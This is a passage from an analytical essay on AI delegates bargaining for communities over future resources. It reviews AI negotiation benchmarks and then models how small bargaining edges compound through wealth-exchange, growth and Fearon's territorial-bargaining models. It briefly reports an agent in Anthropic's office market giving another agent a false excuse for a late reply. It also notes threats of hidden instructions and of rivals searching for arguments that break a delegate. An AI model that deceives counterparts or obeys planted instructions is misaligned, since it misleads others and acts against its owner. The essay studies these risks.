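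Shah and colleagues tested four small models from one company, which is too narrow a sample to support their conclusion that negotiating ability does not improve with better models. The larger models in the supply-chain study did respond to stated patience in the right direction. The result from Shah and colleagues still matters for delegates, because a delegate that ignores its own alternatives would be hard to fool with a lie about them but would also gain nothing from its community's strong position.

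### Resistance to manipulation

Deception explains little of these gaps. Liang and Xu's prompts left little to lie about, since they gave both sides the costs, prices and discount factors and kept only the demand private. The differences between providers also remained when Liang and Xu reran their core design with agents that could exchange only numbers, so much of the advantage comes from how a model makes and accepts offers. Conversation did matter for some models. GPT-5-mini buyers, for example, took 42 percent of the profit with conversation and 51 percent without it.

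TERMS-Bench comes closer to testing resistance. Its simulator fixes each offer before a separate language model writes the accompanying message, so the wording never alters the price. Some simulated opponents write in a tone that reflects their real stance, while others keep their tone neutral. All 13 models captured less surplus from the opponents whose tone was informative, though a good negotiator should profit from the extra clue. The loss ranged from 1 to 6 percentage points and was statistically clear for nine of the models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that warm messages draw out needless concessions and that pressure makes the models' play brittle.

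Claude Opus 4.6 was the best bargainer overall, but its skill did not make it harder to sway, and it tied with Grok 4.20 for the largest loss. A second comparison tested models with and without messages. GPT-5 captured 56 percent of the surplus when it saw only prices and actions and 52 percent when it could also read the opponent's messages. GPT-4o-mini did slightly better with the messages.

The simulator also has a hostile setting, with hardball offers and pressing messages, where most models captured the least surplus. Some of that drop must come from the tougher offers. More importantly, the model that writes the messages may not introduce any new number, deadline or factual claim. TERMS-Bench can therefore measure how a delegate reacts to tone, but not how it reacts to lies about fallbacks or the value of the goods, which can make a community lose more than the surplus.

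Anthropic did not make its market especially adversarial either. The company warns that in the future, people might get an agent to reveal information it should keep private, or hide instructions in the material it reads so that it acts against its owner. Agents also made false statements without being attacked. While arranging a day out with an employee's dog, one agent falsely said its reply was late because it had been busy moving into a new place, and the other agent had no way to check.

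Weak models also accept losing contracts without being manipulated into them. Liang and Xu told every agent to refuse contracts that lost money, but GPT-4o-mini's negotiations ended in one 36 percent of the time and Qwen2.5-14B's 20 percent, mostly because an agent had miscalculated revenue. The rate was 3 percent for Gemini-2.5-Flash and at or close to zero for the six stronger models. A model that makes this mistake without being deceived would presumably also make it against a liar. Avoiding the mistake is weaker evidence that a model could resist a liar, because the agents could work out the profit from numbers they already had.

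A direct measurement would run the same delegate against the same opponent twice, once with the opponent honest and once with it free to deceive, and compare the terms. It would have to look at the worst result as well as the average, because an attacker that can get a copy of the delegate can rehearse against it until it finds an argument that works. For a single settlement over a very large stake, the delegate's result against that argument matters more than its average over 1,800 ordinary negotiations.

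### Larger stakes

Some of these results seem to hold across settings. Zhang and colleagues repeated their test with price histories for 831 Amazon products in place of abstract numbers, and the ranking of the 11 models they retested barely changed. But both versions involved haggling over a single price. A bargain between value communities would cover many things at once, and the two sides would value them differently.

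In the Amazon version, the models could see each product's average, highest and lowest past price, and the loss from informative messages shrank for all 11 of them. An outside reference price seems to make a model less susceptible to its opponent's tone. Unsettled galaxies have no price history, which is a reason to expect models to be more vulnerable when negotiating over them.

People would also prepare more carefully if the stakes were larger. A community dividing galaxies could spend far more on its delegate than an employee spends on selling a bike, and it could check every draft with several independent models. Its rivals would have just as much reason to invest in attacks, and none of the experiments shows whether the attacks or the defenses would prevail.

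These measurements also go out of date quickly. By the time TERMS-Bench appeared in May 2026, Opus 4.5 had two successors, and the newer one had scored worse than the older. Liang and Xu expect some patterns to last, such as differences between providers and loss-making contracts being concentrated among weaker models, but they warn that specific shares and rankings need regular updating. How long an advantage lasts depends on how fast the weaker side's models catch up.

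Anthropic raises, but does not answer, the separate question of whether an edge grows from deal to deal. Sharp and colleagues also mention the risk that agents will widen early advantages in people's social connections. In the supply-chain study and the house sales, every negotiation starts afresh. The office agents made several deals from one budget, but the analysis compares their prices without tracking how their holdings grew.

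Only TERMS-Bench carries money forward from one deal to the next. In one mode, a model starts with $100 and makes 50 deals in a row. It pays about $11 in running costs per deal and goes bankrupt if its cash falls below zero. It also keeps its notes on five suppliers that it meets repeatedly. The five best models finished with between $380 and $443 on average. Grok 4.20 finished with $110, and GPT-4o-mini finished with $21 after going bankrupt in half its sessions. Each average comes from only four sessions, so the order among the top five is unreliable.

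Zhang and colleagues describe these gains and errors as compounding. In their accounts, however, the profit available in the next deal does not depend on how much cash the model has, except that bankruptcy ends the session. A model with more cash cannot buy more or hold out longer than one with less. GPT-5.5 finished $270 ahead of Grok 4.20 after 50 deals, an average of $5.40 per deal. The ratio between their final balances looks large because running costs used up nearly everything Grok earned.

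## Repeated deals: when a small edge adds up and when it multiplies

For a small edge to grow into near-total control, the winnings from one deal must increase the winnings from the next. In TERMS-Bench, models carried cash forward from one deal to the next, but this did not increase their later winnings.

### Gains that add

When two communities split 100 new units of resources 51 to 49 in every deal, the leader gains two more units than its rival each time, but its share stays at 51 percent.

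Deals like these also dilute earlier inequality. A community that starts with 10 of the first 100 units and then gets 49 of every new 100 holds 48.6 percent of the total after a hundred deals.

Larger deals do not change this. Suppose each deal creates a surplus equal to 1 percent of everything the two sides hold, and one delegate takes 59 percent of it, as Google's flagship model did on average against Alibaba's. If the sides start level, the leader has 55.7 percent of the total after a hundred deals. With more deals, its share approaches 59 percent but never passes it. The Nash solution divides each surplus according to the delegates' weights, regardless of what the sides already own. An edge in bargaining weight therefore adds up but does not multiply, unless past winnings also increase the weight.

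Luck matters little when the gains from many deals add up. If each deal splits 55 to 45 and the better delegate gets the larger part 60 percent of the time, it averages 51 percent. After a hundred deals, there is a more than 95 percent chance that its overall share is between 50 and 52 percent.

### Gains that multiply

An edge has a very different effect if each side's gain is proportional to what it already holds. Suppose every round increases the better-represented community's holdings by 5 percent and the other's by just under 4 percent. The ratio between them then grows by 1 percent per round. If the ratio starts at R and the relative gain per round is g,

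ratio after n rounds = R × (1 + g)^n.

The number of rounds needed to reach a given ratio is therefore ln(target ratio / R) / ln(1 + g). The table starts from equal holdings.

| Relative gain per round | Rounds to 2 to 1 | Rounds to 9 to 1 | Rounds to 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 694 | 2,199 | 4,598 |
| 1% | 70 | 221 | 462 |
| 4.1% (51 to 49) | 18 | 55 | 115 |
| 10% | 8 | 24 | 49 |

For small edges, reaching 99 to 1 takes about 4.6 divided by g rounds, so an edge a tenth as large takes ten times as long.

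Each round changes the split only slightly. When the sides have equal shares, a 1 percent relative gain moves a quarter of a percentage point of the total. When the split is 90 to 10, it moves less than a tenth of a point, because the smaller side has less left to lose.

Gains from bargaining can multiply when a deal puts existing holdings at risk as well as new surplus, as when a delegate misjudges what its community's resources are worth. If such mistakes recur and each one reduces the community's holdings by the same percentage, the holdings shrink exponentially.

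### The yard-sale model

In 2002, the physicist Anirban Chakraborti proposed a simple model of repeated mistakes about value. Börgers and Greengard (2023), in *A new probabilistic analysis of the yard-sale model*, call it a caricature of people trading. Two traders meet at random, and one overpays, perhaps for lack of information. The overpayment is a fraction of the poorer trader's wealth, and a fair coin decides which trader gains, so each trader's expected gain is zero.

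One trader still ends up with practically everything. Because the coin is fair, each trader's expected wealth never changes. According to a mathematical theorem, a quantity that stays between fixed limits and has no tendency to rise or fall eventually settles down. Wealth can settle only once the stakes have shrunk to almost nothing, which means that one trader holds nearly all of it. Since each trader ends with either everything or nothing and its expected wealth stays the same, a trader that starts with 30 percent of the wealth has a 30 percent chance of ending with everything. Börgers and Greengard point out that making some traders more cautious, so that they stake less, does not change these odds.

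Repeated bets on a fair coin can concentrate wealth because losses and gains of the same percentage do not cancel. Suppose two parties have 50 units each and stake 10 percent of the poorer one's holdings on each toss. If the first party loses, it has 45, so winning the next toss gains it only 4.5 and brings it to 49.5. Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Oligarchy as a Phase Transition*, explain that the richer party can survive a longer run of losses because the same stake is a smaller part of its wealth.

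An edge in the poorer party's favour can offset this, if it is large enough. Bustos-Guajardo and Moukarzel (2012), in *Yard-Sale exchange on networks*, derive how large it must be. A party much poorer than its partners always stakes a fraction f of its own wealth. With probability p it wins, and its wealth is multiplied by 1 + f. Otherwise its wealth is multiplied by 1 − f. Over many deals its wealth typically grows or shrinks at the average logarithmic rate

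p ln(1 + f) + (1 − p) ln(1 − f).

Setting this to zero gives the win rate at which the party holds its ground:

p* = ln(1 − f) / [ln(1 − f) − ln(1 + f)].

With a 10 percent stake, the break-even win rate p* is 0.525, so a poor party that wins 51 percent of its deals typically loses ground despite its edge. If it starts with 100 units and makes 100 deals, it ends with 122 units on average, because a few lucky runs pull the average up. In a typical run, with 51 wins and 49 losses, it ends with 74.

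The same arithmetic applies when two communities start level and one has a slightly better delegate. Either can fall behind through bad luck, and if the better-represented one falls far behind while its win rate p is below p*, it will probably not recover. If we treat the deals as a continuous random walk, the better-represented community's chance of eventually holding everything is about 1/2 + (2p − 1)/f, capped at 1.

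| Stake, as a fraction of the poorer side's holdings | Win rate a much poorer side needs | Chance that a side with a 51% win rate ends with everything |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 55.0% | about 60% |
| 10% | 52.5% | about 70% |
| 5% | 51.3% | about 90% |
| 1% | 50.3% | about 100% |

When the communities stake large parts of their holdings on each deal, luck mostly decides which of them takes everything. Over many small deals, the better delegate's edge determines the outcome. With 1 percent stakes, that delegate's community is nearly certain to end up with everything, but this takes much longer.

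### Whose wealth sets the stake

All of this depends on the stake being a fraction of the poorer side's wealth. *On the Statistical Physics of Wealth Distribution* (2025) contrasts this with a rule in which the loser pays a fraction of its own wealth. Under that rule, the distribution settles without one trader taking all the wealth, because rich traders risk far more in each deal.

Suppose two communities make repeated deals, and the loser of each deal hands over a tenth of what it has. A community with share s of the total has 0.9s + 0.1 after a win and 0.9s after a loss, so on average its share moves a tenth of the way towards its win rate. Even though every deal puts existing holdings at risk, a community that wins 51 percent of the time ends up with only about 51 percent of the total on average, and its share typically swings about 11 points either way.

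Which rule fits bargains between value communities depends on how a delegate can be fooled. If both sides believe they are exchanging goods of equal value, neither can stake more than the poorer one owns, as in the yard-sale model. This is why each community could convert only ten galaxies in the 90–10 example of moral trade. Boghosian and colleagues also find the yard-sale rule more realistic for ordinary commerce, since people rarely risk all they own in one transaction. But if a large community's delegate controls a fixed fraction of its resources, and a rival can trick the delegate into giving that fraction away, the large community loses more than a small one would. Deception would then tend to narrow the gap between the two sides.

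These models leave out most of what real economies do. Greenberg and Gao (2023) review the field in *Twenty-five years of random asset exchange modeling* and argue that its models need to represent economic structure more explicitly before they can explain much more. Traders in the basic yard-sale model also cannot refuse a deal, so the model shows how losses accumulate if a community keeps trading on bad terms, but not whether the community would keep trading.

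### Redistribution and the advantage of wealth

Börgers and Greengard note that any regular tax on wealth, however small, prevents one trader from taking everything if the proceeds are shared equally among all traders. But the share this guarantees can be small. With two traders and a 1 percent tax per round, each is sure of only half a percent of the total wealth.

Boghosian and colleagues studied what happens when redistribution competes with an advantage for the rich. In their version, the richer trader is more likely to win, and the bias grows with the difference in wealth. If z measures the strength of this advantage and t the rate of redistribution on the largest fortunes, no trader ends up with a substantial fraction of all wealth as long as z is no greater than t. Above that point an oligarch appears, and its final share is

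1 − t/z.

The oligarch holds a fifth of all wealth when the advantage is 25 percent stronger than redistribution, half when it is twice as strong, and 90 percent when it is ten times as strong. The outcome also depends on how the advantage varies with the wealth gap. In an earlier model by Moukarzel and colleagues, the richer trader had the same extra chance of winning however small the gap. Past the critical point, the outcome in that model jumped straight to one trader holding everything.

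In *The Growth of Oligarchy in a Yard-Sale Model of Asset Exchange*, Boghosian, Devitt-Lee and Wang (2016) showed that the oligarch's share, c, grows at a rate of c × [z(1 − c) − t]. Without redistribution, this is the multiplying case again, because the ratio between the oligarch's wealth and everyone else's grows by a constant percentage per unit of time. With redistribution, the growth slows and stops at the final share given above.

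These results describe a very large population of traders, so they are only a rough guide to bargaining among a few value communities, which would pay no tax unless they agreed to one. They do suggest that a settlement can leave the advantage of being large in place, as long as it returns resources to the smaller parties at least as fast as they lose them to the larger ones.

### Who can trade with whom

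In the models so far, any trader can meet any other. Bustos-Guajardo and Moukarzel restricted each trader to a fixed set of neighbours, arranged in a ring, a square grid or a random network. The win rate that a poor party needed to avoid ruin was the same in every arrangement. Below that rate, wealth gathered with many locally rich traders instead of just one. Each was surrounded by neighbours with almost nothing, and trade then effectively stopped. On the ring, about 40 percent of traders kept some wealth. In random networks the fraction was roughly 2 divided by the average number of neighbours.

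Vazquez Von Bibow and Perotti (2025), in *Study of the Extended Yard Sale model of wealth distribution*, added redistribution and an advantage for the richer trader to a model of trade on random networks. Wealth still began to concentrate about where the two forces balanced, but only locally. Rich traders were not neighbours, because two rich traders who are linked keep trading until one is ruined.

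*Scaling in local to global condensation of wealth on sparse networks* (2023) describes an early phase in which wealth concentrates locally, and suggests that real economies may not have existed long enough for it to gather in one place.

If value communities spread out and each deals only with those nearby, a small edge might therefore produce several regional leaders. Distance would also limit how many rounds of bargaining they could hold. Before anyone leaves Earth, every delegate can talk to every other, which favours a single winner.

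### More accurate beliefs and more patience

Traders can also gain by having more accurate beliefs. The economists Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman argued in the 1950s that markets drive out people who predict badly. Leoni recounts in *Market Power, Survival and Accuracy of Predictions in Financial Markets* how later economists tested this idea in formal models. Alvaro Sandroni showed in 2000 that it holds if markets are complete, meaning that people can trade on every possible future event. Lawrence Blume and David Easley showed that it holds whenever trade leaves nobody able to gain without someone else losing, as competitive trade in complete markets does.

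For example, two traders bet on every toss of a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. Each divides their wealth between heads and tails according to the probabilities they believe. One knows the true figure and the other thinks the coin is fair. Each toss multiplies the ratio of the better-informed trader's wealth to the other's by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the result, which is 1.2 after heads (0.6/0.5) and 0.8 after tails (0.4/0.5). The better-informed trader typically gains about 2 percent per toss on the other and is ahead by 99 to 1 after about 230 tosses.

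If the other trader believes 59 percent instead of 50, the gain falls to about 0.02 percent per toss, and reaching 99 to 1 takes about 22,000 tosses. An error a tenth as large takes roughly a hundred times as long to have the same effect. Between two delegates with almost equally good judgement, shares would therefore diverge much more slowly than they would under a steady difference in prices.

Selection by accuracy also depends on several conditions:

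- *Complete markets.* According to Leoni, Blume and Easley found that a trader with poor predictions may survive in incomplete markets. Such a trader may be unable to make the bets that would ruin it.
- *Bets that settle.* The coin trader loses money because each toss shows who was right. A claim about what a distant galaxy will be worth may stay untested for millions of years.
- *Willingness to trade.* In Leoni's model each trader receives a regular income and can always keep it by refusing to trade, so a trader vanishes only because of the trades it chooses.
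- *Equal patience.* Leoni's main result assumes that everyone discounts the future at the same rate.

Leoni finds that a trader large enough to move prices for its own benefit still vanishes if the market predicts correctly and the trader's predictions stay worse. In his example, the large trader wrongly believes that one outcome will become certain, so it uses its influence to buy more claims that pay off in that event and sells its claims on what actually happens. An early lead therefore would not protect a community whose delegate was easy to mislead about the facts.

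Differences in patience also multiply, and can multiply much faster than differences in accuracy. Kochov and Song (2022), in *Intertemporal Hedging and Trade in Repeated Games with Recursive Utility*, recall Frank Ramsey's conjecture that less patient people would keep borrowing against their future wealth until they had nothing left. Later work confirmed it in many settings. Suppose two traders with logarithmic preferences, for whom each doubling of consumption is worth the same, have discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98. The ratio of the more patient trader's consumption to the other's rises by about 1 percent per period and reaches 99 to 1 after 453 periods. That is about fifty times as fast as the gain from knowing that a coin has a 60 percent chance of heads when a rival believes 59 percent.

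Kochov and Song also study players whose patience depends on how well they are doing. If success makes people more patient, a lead can reinforce itself and the player who falls behind ends up impoverished, unless the players agree on an efficient outcome that treats them equally. If success makes people less patient, efficient play has them taking turns at the better position. Kochov and Song see no reason to assume that either pattern is the general rule. For communities that bargain through AI delegates, which pattern applies may be partly a design choice, since a community can keep its delegate's patience constant as its holdings change.

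### Growth rates

Communities can also become more unequal without lopsided deals if their resources grow at different rates. Tom Davidson's essay *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (Forethought, 2025) starts with the simplest case. The American economy is about eight times as large as the British one, and that ratio will stay the same if both grow at the same exponential rate.

A small permanent difference in rates is enough to change that. According to *The staggering welfare consequences of catch up growth*, income per head in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's in 1800 and is about a twenty-fifth today. Growing roughly 0.7 percentage points a year more slowly than Britain for more than two centuries would produce that change.

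Davidson's main concern is growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) attributes the acceleration of world output over the past 10,000 years to labour, capital and technology all increasing as output rose. Advanced AI could restore this loop by letting countries turn output directly into more AI workers. The 2025 essay acknowledges that most economists do not expect such an acceleration.

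In the simplest version, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size, so an economy that starts at size Y₀ has size Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t) at time t, where k is a constant. The table compares two economies that start at 51 and 49 percent of the total and follow this formula separately.

| Growth of the larger economy since the start | Its share with accelerating growth | Its share with equal exponential growth |
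|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 52.0% | 51% |
| 10-fold | 58.5% | 51% |
| 100-fold | 83.6% | 51% |
| 1,000-fold | 97.7% | 51% |

Under the formula, the larger economy becomes infinite at a finite time, which no real economy could do. How far the two economies diverge therefore depends on how much they can grow before they reach physical limits. If growth stops after a tenfold increase, an economy that starts with 51 percent of the total ends with less than 60 percent.

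The example also keeps the two economies separate. If they trade freely, they grow more as a single economy would, and if technology spreads, the smaller can copy what the larger invents. Forethought concludes that a leader could probably outgrow everyone else only through a deliberate, well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading.

Such a lead could be temporary, because the leader would stop growing when it reached the limits of technology and the others could catch up. Claiming resources in space would make the lead permanent. If a country with 90 percent of world output claimed 90 percent of the solar system, its share would not rise, but that share would no longer depend on staying ahead in technology. The essay leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of output could claim more than 60 percent.

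A similar pattern appears when the total is fixed. In *Self-similar Inequality Dynamics in Biased Competition for a Conserved Resource*, Bartolucci and Bauermann (2026) model agents that compete for a constant total, where the larger one always gains from the smaller. Agents above a critical size grow, those below it shrink, and the critical size keeps rising. One of their real examples is American farmland, whose area has stayed about the same since the mid-twentieth century while farms have become fewer and, on average, larger.

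How fast concentration happens depends on how the larger agent's advantage grows with its size. If the advantage grows more slowly than size, the critical size rises as a power of time. If it grows in proportion to size, the critical size rises exponentially. If it grows faster than size, a vanishing fraction of the agents takes everything within a finite time. Concentration happens in all three cases, and in a simulation of the slowest case, initial differences of about 1 percent were enough to start it.

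### When a series of value bargains would multiply

The first division of unclaimed galaxies does not put existing holdings at risk, so a small edge in that bargain would by itself lead to only a small difference in shares. Later deals would not multiply that difference if they only gave each side a fixed share of each new surplus. They would have to put at risk what the communities already own, through swaps of territory, loans or trades in which one side misjudges what it gives up.

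For a small edge to compound, the better-represented community must also risk no more than its rival when its delegate makes a mistake. If each delegate can lose a fixed percentage of its own community's holdings, the leader has more to lose, and its share stays near its win rate. Rules that limit every exchange to what the smaller side can match remove this protection against a lopsided split.

The number of deals matters as much as the size of the edge. Suppose each deal reopens 1 percent of the smaller community's holdings, and its weaker delegate loses a tenth of that, or 0.1 percent of the community's holdings. From an even start, the leader has 51 percent after 20 deals, but needs about 3,900 to reach 99 percent. Delegates that can negotiate in seconds could get through that many before the first probes leave, but communities millions of light-years apart could not. An edge that faded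 after the first few hundred deals would leave the leader with a modest majority.

Finally, the edge compounds only if the losing community keeps trading and loses resources faster than it regains them. A community that knew it was losing 0.1 percent on each deal could stop and keep what it had. A community would keep trading only if the gains from trade were worth more to it than the loss, or if its delegate kept reporting each deal as a good one.

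## Deals that change each side's power in the next deal

A community that keeps losing on its trades can stop trading and keep what it has, but only if nobody can take its resources by force. If a rival can, what each side gets without a deal depends on its strength, which may depend on what it won in earlier deals. If so, a concession in one deal weakens a community's position in the next.

The political scientist James Fearon, whose account of war and settlement Tomasik uses, modelled this problem in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (1996). His main example is territory, which states value for its own sake and also adds to their military strength. He notes that the same problem could arise between firms that divide a market under the threat of a price war, or between political parties negotiating an electoral system that will affect how many seats each wins.

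### Giving up land slice by slice

In Fearon's model, two states repeatedly divide all the territory between them. In each round, state 1 proposes a division, and state 2 accepts it or goes to war. If state 2 accepts, each state benefits from its share for that round. Both sides suffer losses in a war, which ends the game and gives the winner all the territory for good. State 1's chance of winning depends on how much territory it held in the previous round, because a state needs time to turn new land into military strength. Both states know all this and discount the future at the same rate.

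Suppose two states each hold half the land, a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land, and the discount factor is 0.9. Holding all the land for one round is worth 1 unit, so holding it forever is worth 10. If state 2 fights, it has an even chance of winning 10 units and loses 0.5 either way, so fighting is worth 4.5.

State 1 now demands 50.5 percent of the land. If state 2 accepts, it gets 49.5 percent for a round, worth 0.495, and can still fight in the next round with a 49.5 percent chance of winning. That option will be worth 4.45, or 4.005 after one round of discounting, so accepting is worth 4.5 in total. Fighting now is also worth 4.5, so state 2 accepts. If state 1 had demanded 51 percent, accepting would have been worth only 4.45, and state 2 would have fought. State 1 also prefers the smaller demand to war, because state 2 gets 4.5 either way and state 1 keeps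 everything saved by avoiding war.

The next round repeats the calculation with the border half a point further on, and state 2 gives up another half point. After 100 rounds, state 2 has lost everything without any fighting. Fearon calls this pattern "salami tactics", a term from Thomas Schelling. State 2 cannot credibly threaten war over a thin enough slice, so state 1 can take one slice after another.

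State 2 makes no mistake by its own standards. Its hundred rounds of shrinking territory are together worth 4.5 at the start, the same as an immediate war, because it gives distant rounds almost no weight. Land in round 60 counts for less than a five-hundredth as much as land today. A more patient state gives up less land each round. With a discount factor of 0.99, its share falls by 0.005 percentage points per round, and it is eliminated after 10,000 rounds.

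State 2 gives up land more slowly when it knows that land adds to strength. If the odds of winning a war stayed at 50–50 wherever the border was, state 1 could demand 55 percent of the land at once, but it would never get more. When land affects the odds, state 1 needs ten rounds to gain those five points, but it keeps gaining land afterward.

### When the slide stops and when it runs away

The result changes if a state's chance of winning differs from its share. Fearon's linear version sets state 1's chance of winning at

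p = 1/2 + b × (x − 1/2),

where x is its share and p cannot go below 0 or above 1. The slope b measures how much an extra point of territory improves the odds. Fearon calls the situation *defence-dominant* if b is below 1, because a small state still has a fair chance against a large one. With b = 0.5, a state that holds 20 percent of the land wins 35 percent of the time. He calls it *offence-dominant* if b is above 1. With b = 1.5, the same state wins 5 percent of the time.

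If d is the discount factor and c is state 2's cost of war, the demand that leaves state 2 just willing to accept is

x(t) = A + B × x(t − 1), with

A = [½(1 − b)(1 − d) + c(1 − d)²] / (1 − d + db) and

B = b / (1 − d + db).

A is a fixed amount added in every round, and B determines whether the existing gap between the states shrinks or widens. B is below 1 under defence dominance and above 1 under offence dominance. In both cases, the share that reproduces itself from one round to the next is

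x* = 1/2 + c(1 − d) / (1 − b).

With d = 0.9 and c = 0.5, a slope of 0.5 gives A = 0.0545, B = 0.909 and x* = 60 percent. A slope of 1.5 gives A = −0.0138, B = 1.034 and x* = 40 percent. The table shows how state 1's share changes from several starting points.

| Round | Slope 0.5, start 20% | Slope 0.5, start 50% | Slope 0.5, start 90% | Slope 1.5, start 30% | Slope 1.5, start 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
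| 10 | 44.6% | 56.1% | 71.6% | 26.0% | 54.0% |
| 20 | 54.1% | 58.5% | 64.5% | 20.3% | 59.7% |
| 30 | 57.7% | 59.4% | 61.7% | 5% | 67.7% |
| 40 | 59.1% | 59.8% | 60.7% | 5% | 78.8% |
| 50 | 59.7% | 59.9% | 60.3% | 5% | 100% |

At slope 0.5, state 1 ends up with 60 percent of the land, whatever share it starts with. The ten points above an even split come from its right to make every offer, and they shrink towards zero as the losses from war get smaller or the states become more patient. If state 1 starts with 90 percent, it has to give land away, because its neighbour would win a war 30 percent of the time, and that chance is much better for the neighbour than keeping a tenth of the land.

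At slope 1.5, the tipping point for state 1's share of the land is 40 percent. If the land is split evenly at the start, state 1 gains a third of a percentage point in the first round and more in each later one. Once it holds 83 percent, it is almost certain to win a war, so it takes nearly all the rest in a single step. It has everything after about 45 rounds. If it starts with 30 percent, it has to concede land round after round even though it makes every offer. It ends with 5 percent, which it keeps only because state 2 would lose as much in a war over that last piece as the land is worth.

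Fearon's explanation depends on how much a concession of land weakens the side that makes it. Under defence dominance, that side's odds of winning a war fall more slowly than its share of the land, so it eventually has so little land relative to its strength that it would rather fight than give up more. Under offence dominance, its odds fall faster than its share, so each concession makes it easier to force into another.

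Fearon proves that the two patterns hold under any bargaining procedure that lets either side fight instead of accepting a deal, as long as the border keeps moving in one direction. The exception is nearly equal divisions under offence dominance. In the example, if war costs both states the same, neither would rather fight than live permanently with a split between 40–60 and 60–40. Fearon conjectures that such a split would last if any change needed both sides' consent. State 1 keeps gaining territory from an even start only because it can present state 2 with a new border each round.

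### Adding a manipulation edge

Fearon's states make no errors, so his model contains no manipulation. The simplest way to add it is to suppose that state 1 can talk state 2's delegate into giving up an extra half a percentage point of the territory in every round, and that state 2 never takes this into account. The rule then becomes x(t) = A + 0.005 + B × x(t − 1).

| Slope | Without the edge | With the edge |
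|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Settles at 56.3% | Settles at 58.0% |
| 0.5 | Settles at 60% | Settles at 65.5% |
| 0.8 | Settles at 75% | Settles at 95.5% |
| 1.5 | Tips at 40% | Tips at 25.5% |
| 3 | Tips at 47.5% | Tips at 40.5% |

At slope 0.5, the edge adds five and a half percentage points of territory, and the gain then stops growing. At slope 1.5, the edge cuts the time a state needs to go from an even split to total control from about 45 rounds to 27. A state that starts with 30 percent of the territory ends with 5 percent if it lacks the edge, but with the edge it takes the whole territory after about 77 rounds.

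The bargaining edge also matters more than the right to make the offers. If state 1's delegate gives away half a point per round, the tipping point at slope 1.5 rises to 54.5 percent. State 1 then loses nearly everything from an even start, which would otherwise have given it total control.

Requiring both sides to consent before the border moves gives little protection, because a manipulated delegate will consent. If a bargaining edge shifts the border by half a percentage point per deal, an even split becomes 60–40 after 20 deals. Beyond that point, at slope 1.5, the larger state would rather fight than accept the current border, so it can force the remaining concessions without manipulation.

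Defence dominance limits the damage only if the edge is small compared with the correction in each round. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a slope of 0.5, each round closes about 9 percent of the distance to the stable share. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 cuts this to 1 percent, and a half-point edge would then carry state 1 to total control. Even an edge of a twentieth of a point would move the stable share by about five points. The table also shows how weak the limit becomes when the slope is close to 1.

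The calculation also assumes state 2 never notices that it would do better by going to war. When state 1 holds 65.5 percent of the land, state 2 holds 34.5 percent, but war would be worth as much to state 2 as permanently holding 37 percent. If state 2 understood this, it would fight or find a better negotiator.

### What would play the part of war

Fearon's model applies to value communities only if one side can try to impose an outcome without the other's consent, as his states can by going to war, and the odds of success depend on resources.

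Before any settlement, each community's bargaining power probably depends on its odds in the contest that a settlement is meant to avoid, such as Tomasik's race to build the first artificial general intelligence. Deals over chips, energy or territory on Earth would change those odds. If the community with slightly more computing power nearly always finishes first, the race is offence-dominant, and a small gain in computing power can greatly change a community's odds. If luck and ideas matter more than scale, a smaller community keeps a fair chance of winning, so its rivals have to offer it a fair share.

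The contest can be nonviolent. Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) treats war as one example of a wider class of cases in which a party accepts a loss to lock in a share of a continuing benefit. Other examples include coups and legislators who make their policies hard for a successor to change. Both sides can also survive the contest. Fearon reports very similar results when a war only moves the border to a place that reflects each side's odds of winning.

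Refusing to trade doesn't play the part of war, because it leaves each side with what it already owns.

Distant galaxies also differ from territory because land on a border adds to an army's strength within years, whereas rights to a galaxy that no probe will reach for millions of years add almost nothing to a community's power in the next round of talks. Communities could therefore divide the distant galaxies without setting off Fearon's sequence, provided they settled the division of computing power, factories and launch sites separately. A series of deals over those nearer resources would be much closer to his model.

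### Whether resources buy a better delegate

A community with a larger share might also get better terms because it could pay for a delegate that is more skilled or harder to manipulate. The experiments with AI negotiators don't test this, because they compared models without varying how much their owners could spend. Opus agents did better than Haiku agents in Anthropic's office market, but a free model did better than GPT-5.5 in TERMS-Bench.

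A small edge can grow if winning one deal strengthens a side in the next. A community whose delegate takes 59 percent of every new surplus ends with about 59 percent of the total if nothing else changes. If each percentage point the community holds above half of the total also adds half a point to the delegate's take, the community's share approaches 68 percent. If each point adds 0.8 of a point, the limit is 95 percent, and if it adds a full point or more, the share grows until the community controls everything. As in Fearon's model, an edge stays bounded if bargaining power rises less than one for one with resources.

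One reason to expect a low number is that a delegate's cost does not depend on the size of the stake. If the best available delegate costs a millionth of what a small community owns, the small community can afford it, and a large community can't use its extra wealth to get a better one. The number would be higher if the quality of a delegate depended on outspending the other side. For instance, if each community used its computing power to search for arguments that break the other's delegate, the larger one could search longer and test its own delegate more thoroughly.

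A larger share can even be a handicap. *When Growth leads to Zero-sum Conflict* (Delgado-Vega and Lee, 2024) models two agents who own shares of a growing pie. In each round, each agent either enlarges the pie or tries to take some of the other's share. The larger owner gains more from growth, so it keeps enlarging the pie while the smaller one takes some of its share. Inequality falls until both are fighting over shares, and after that neither the pie nor the shares change. An agent can always defend its share by fighting for it, and a larger share gives no advantage in the fight. If delegates behaved this way, with a large community too busy with its own projects to contest every clause, small communities would increase their shares over repeated deals. But Delgado-Vega and Lee also find that extreme inequality at the start is more likely to persist.

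### Seizing or holding a galaxy

Communities that have settled space might go to war with each other. 80,000 Hours' *war in space* considers whether the attacker or the defender would have the advantage in a war between two civilisations that each command an entire galaxy. If the defender would, violence wouldn't be worthwhile and there should be little of it.

The physical case for the defender starts with an invasion fleet's difficulty slowing down. Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026) presents the argument that a fleet can use its home galaxy's infrastructure to reach enormous speeds but cannot count on similar help at its destination. It has to carry its own braking fuel, which must also be accelerated, so capturing a galaxy takes far more energy than firing projectiles at it. *Space Warfare Seems Mostly Defense Dominant* reaches the conclusion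 in its title, though its author warns that they are not a physicist and could easily be wrong about specific points.

Closer to Earth, attackers may have the advantage. *Offensive Dominance in Space* (2024), an article in a US military journal, argues that advances in weapons, in moving equipment through space and in tracking objects there all favour attackers, which makes conflict more likely.

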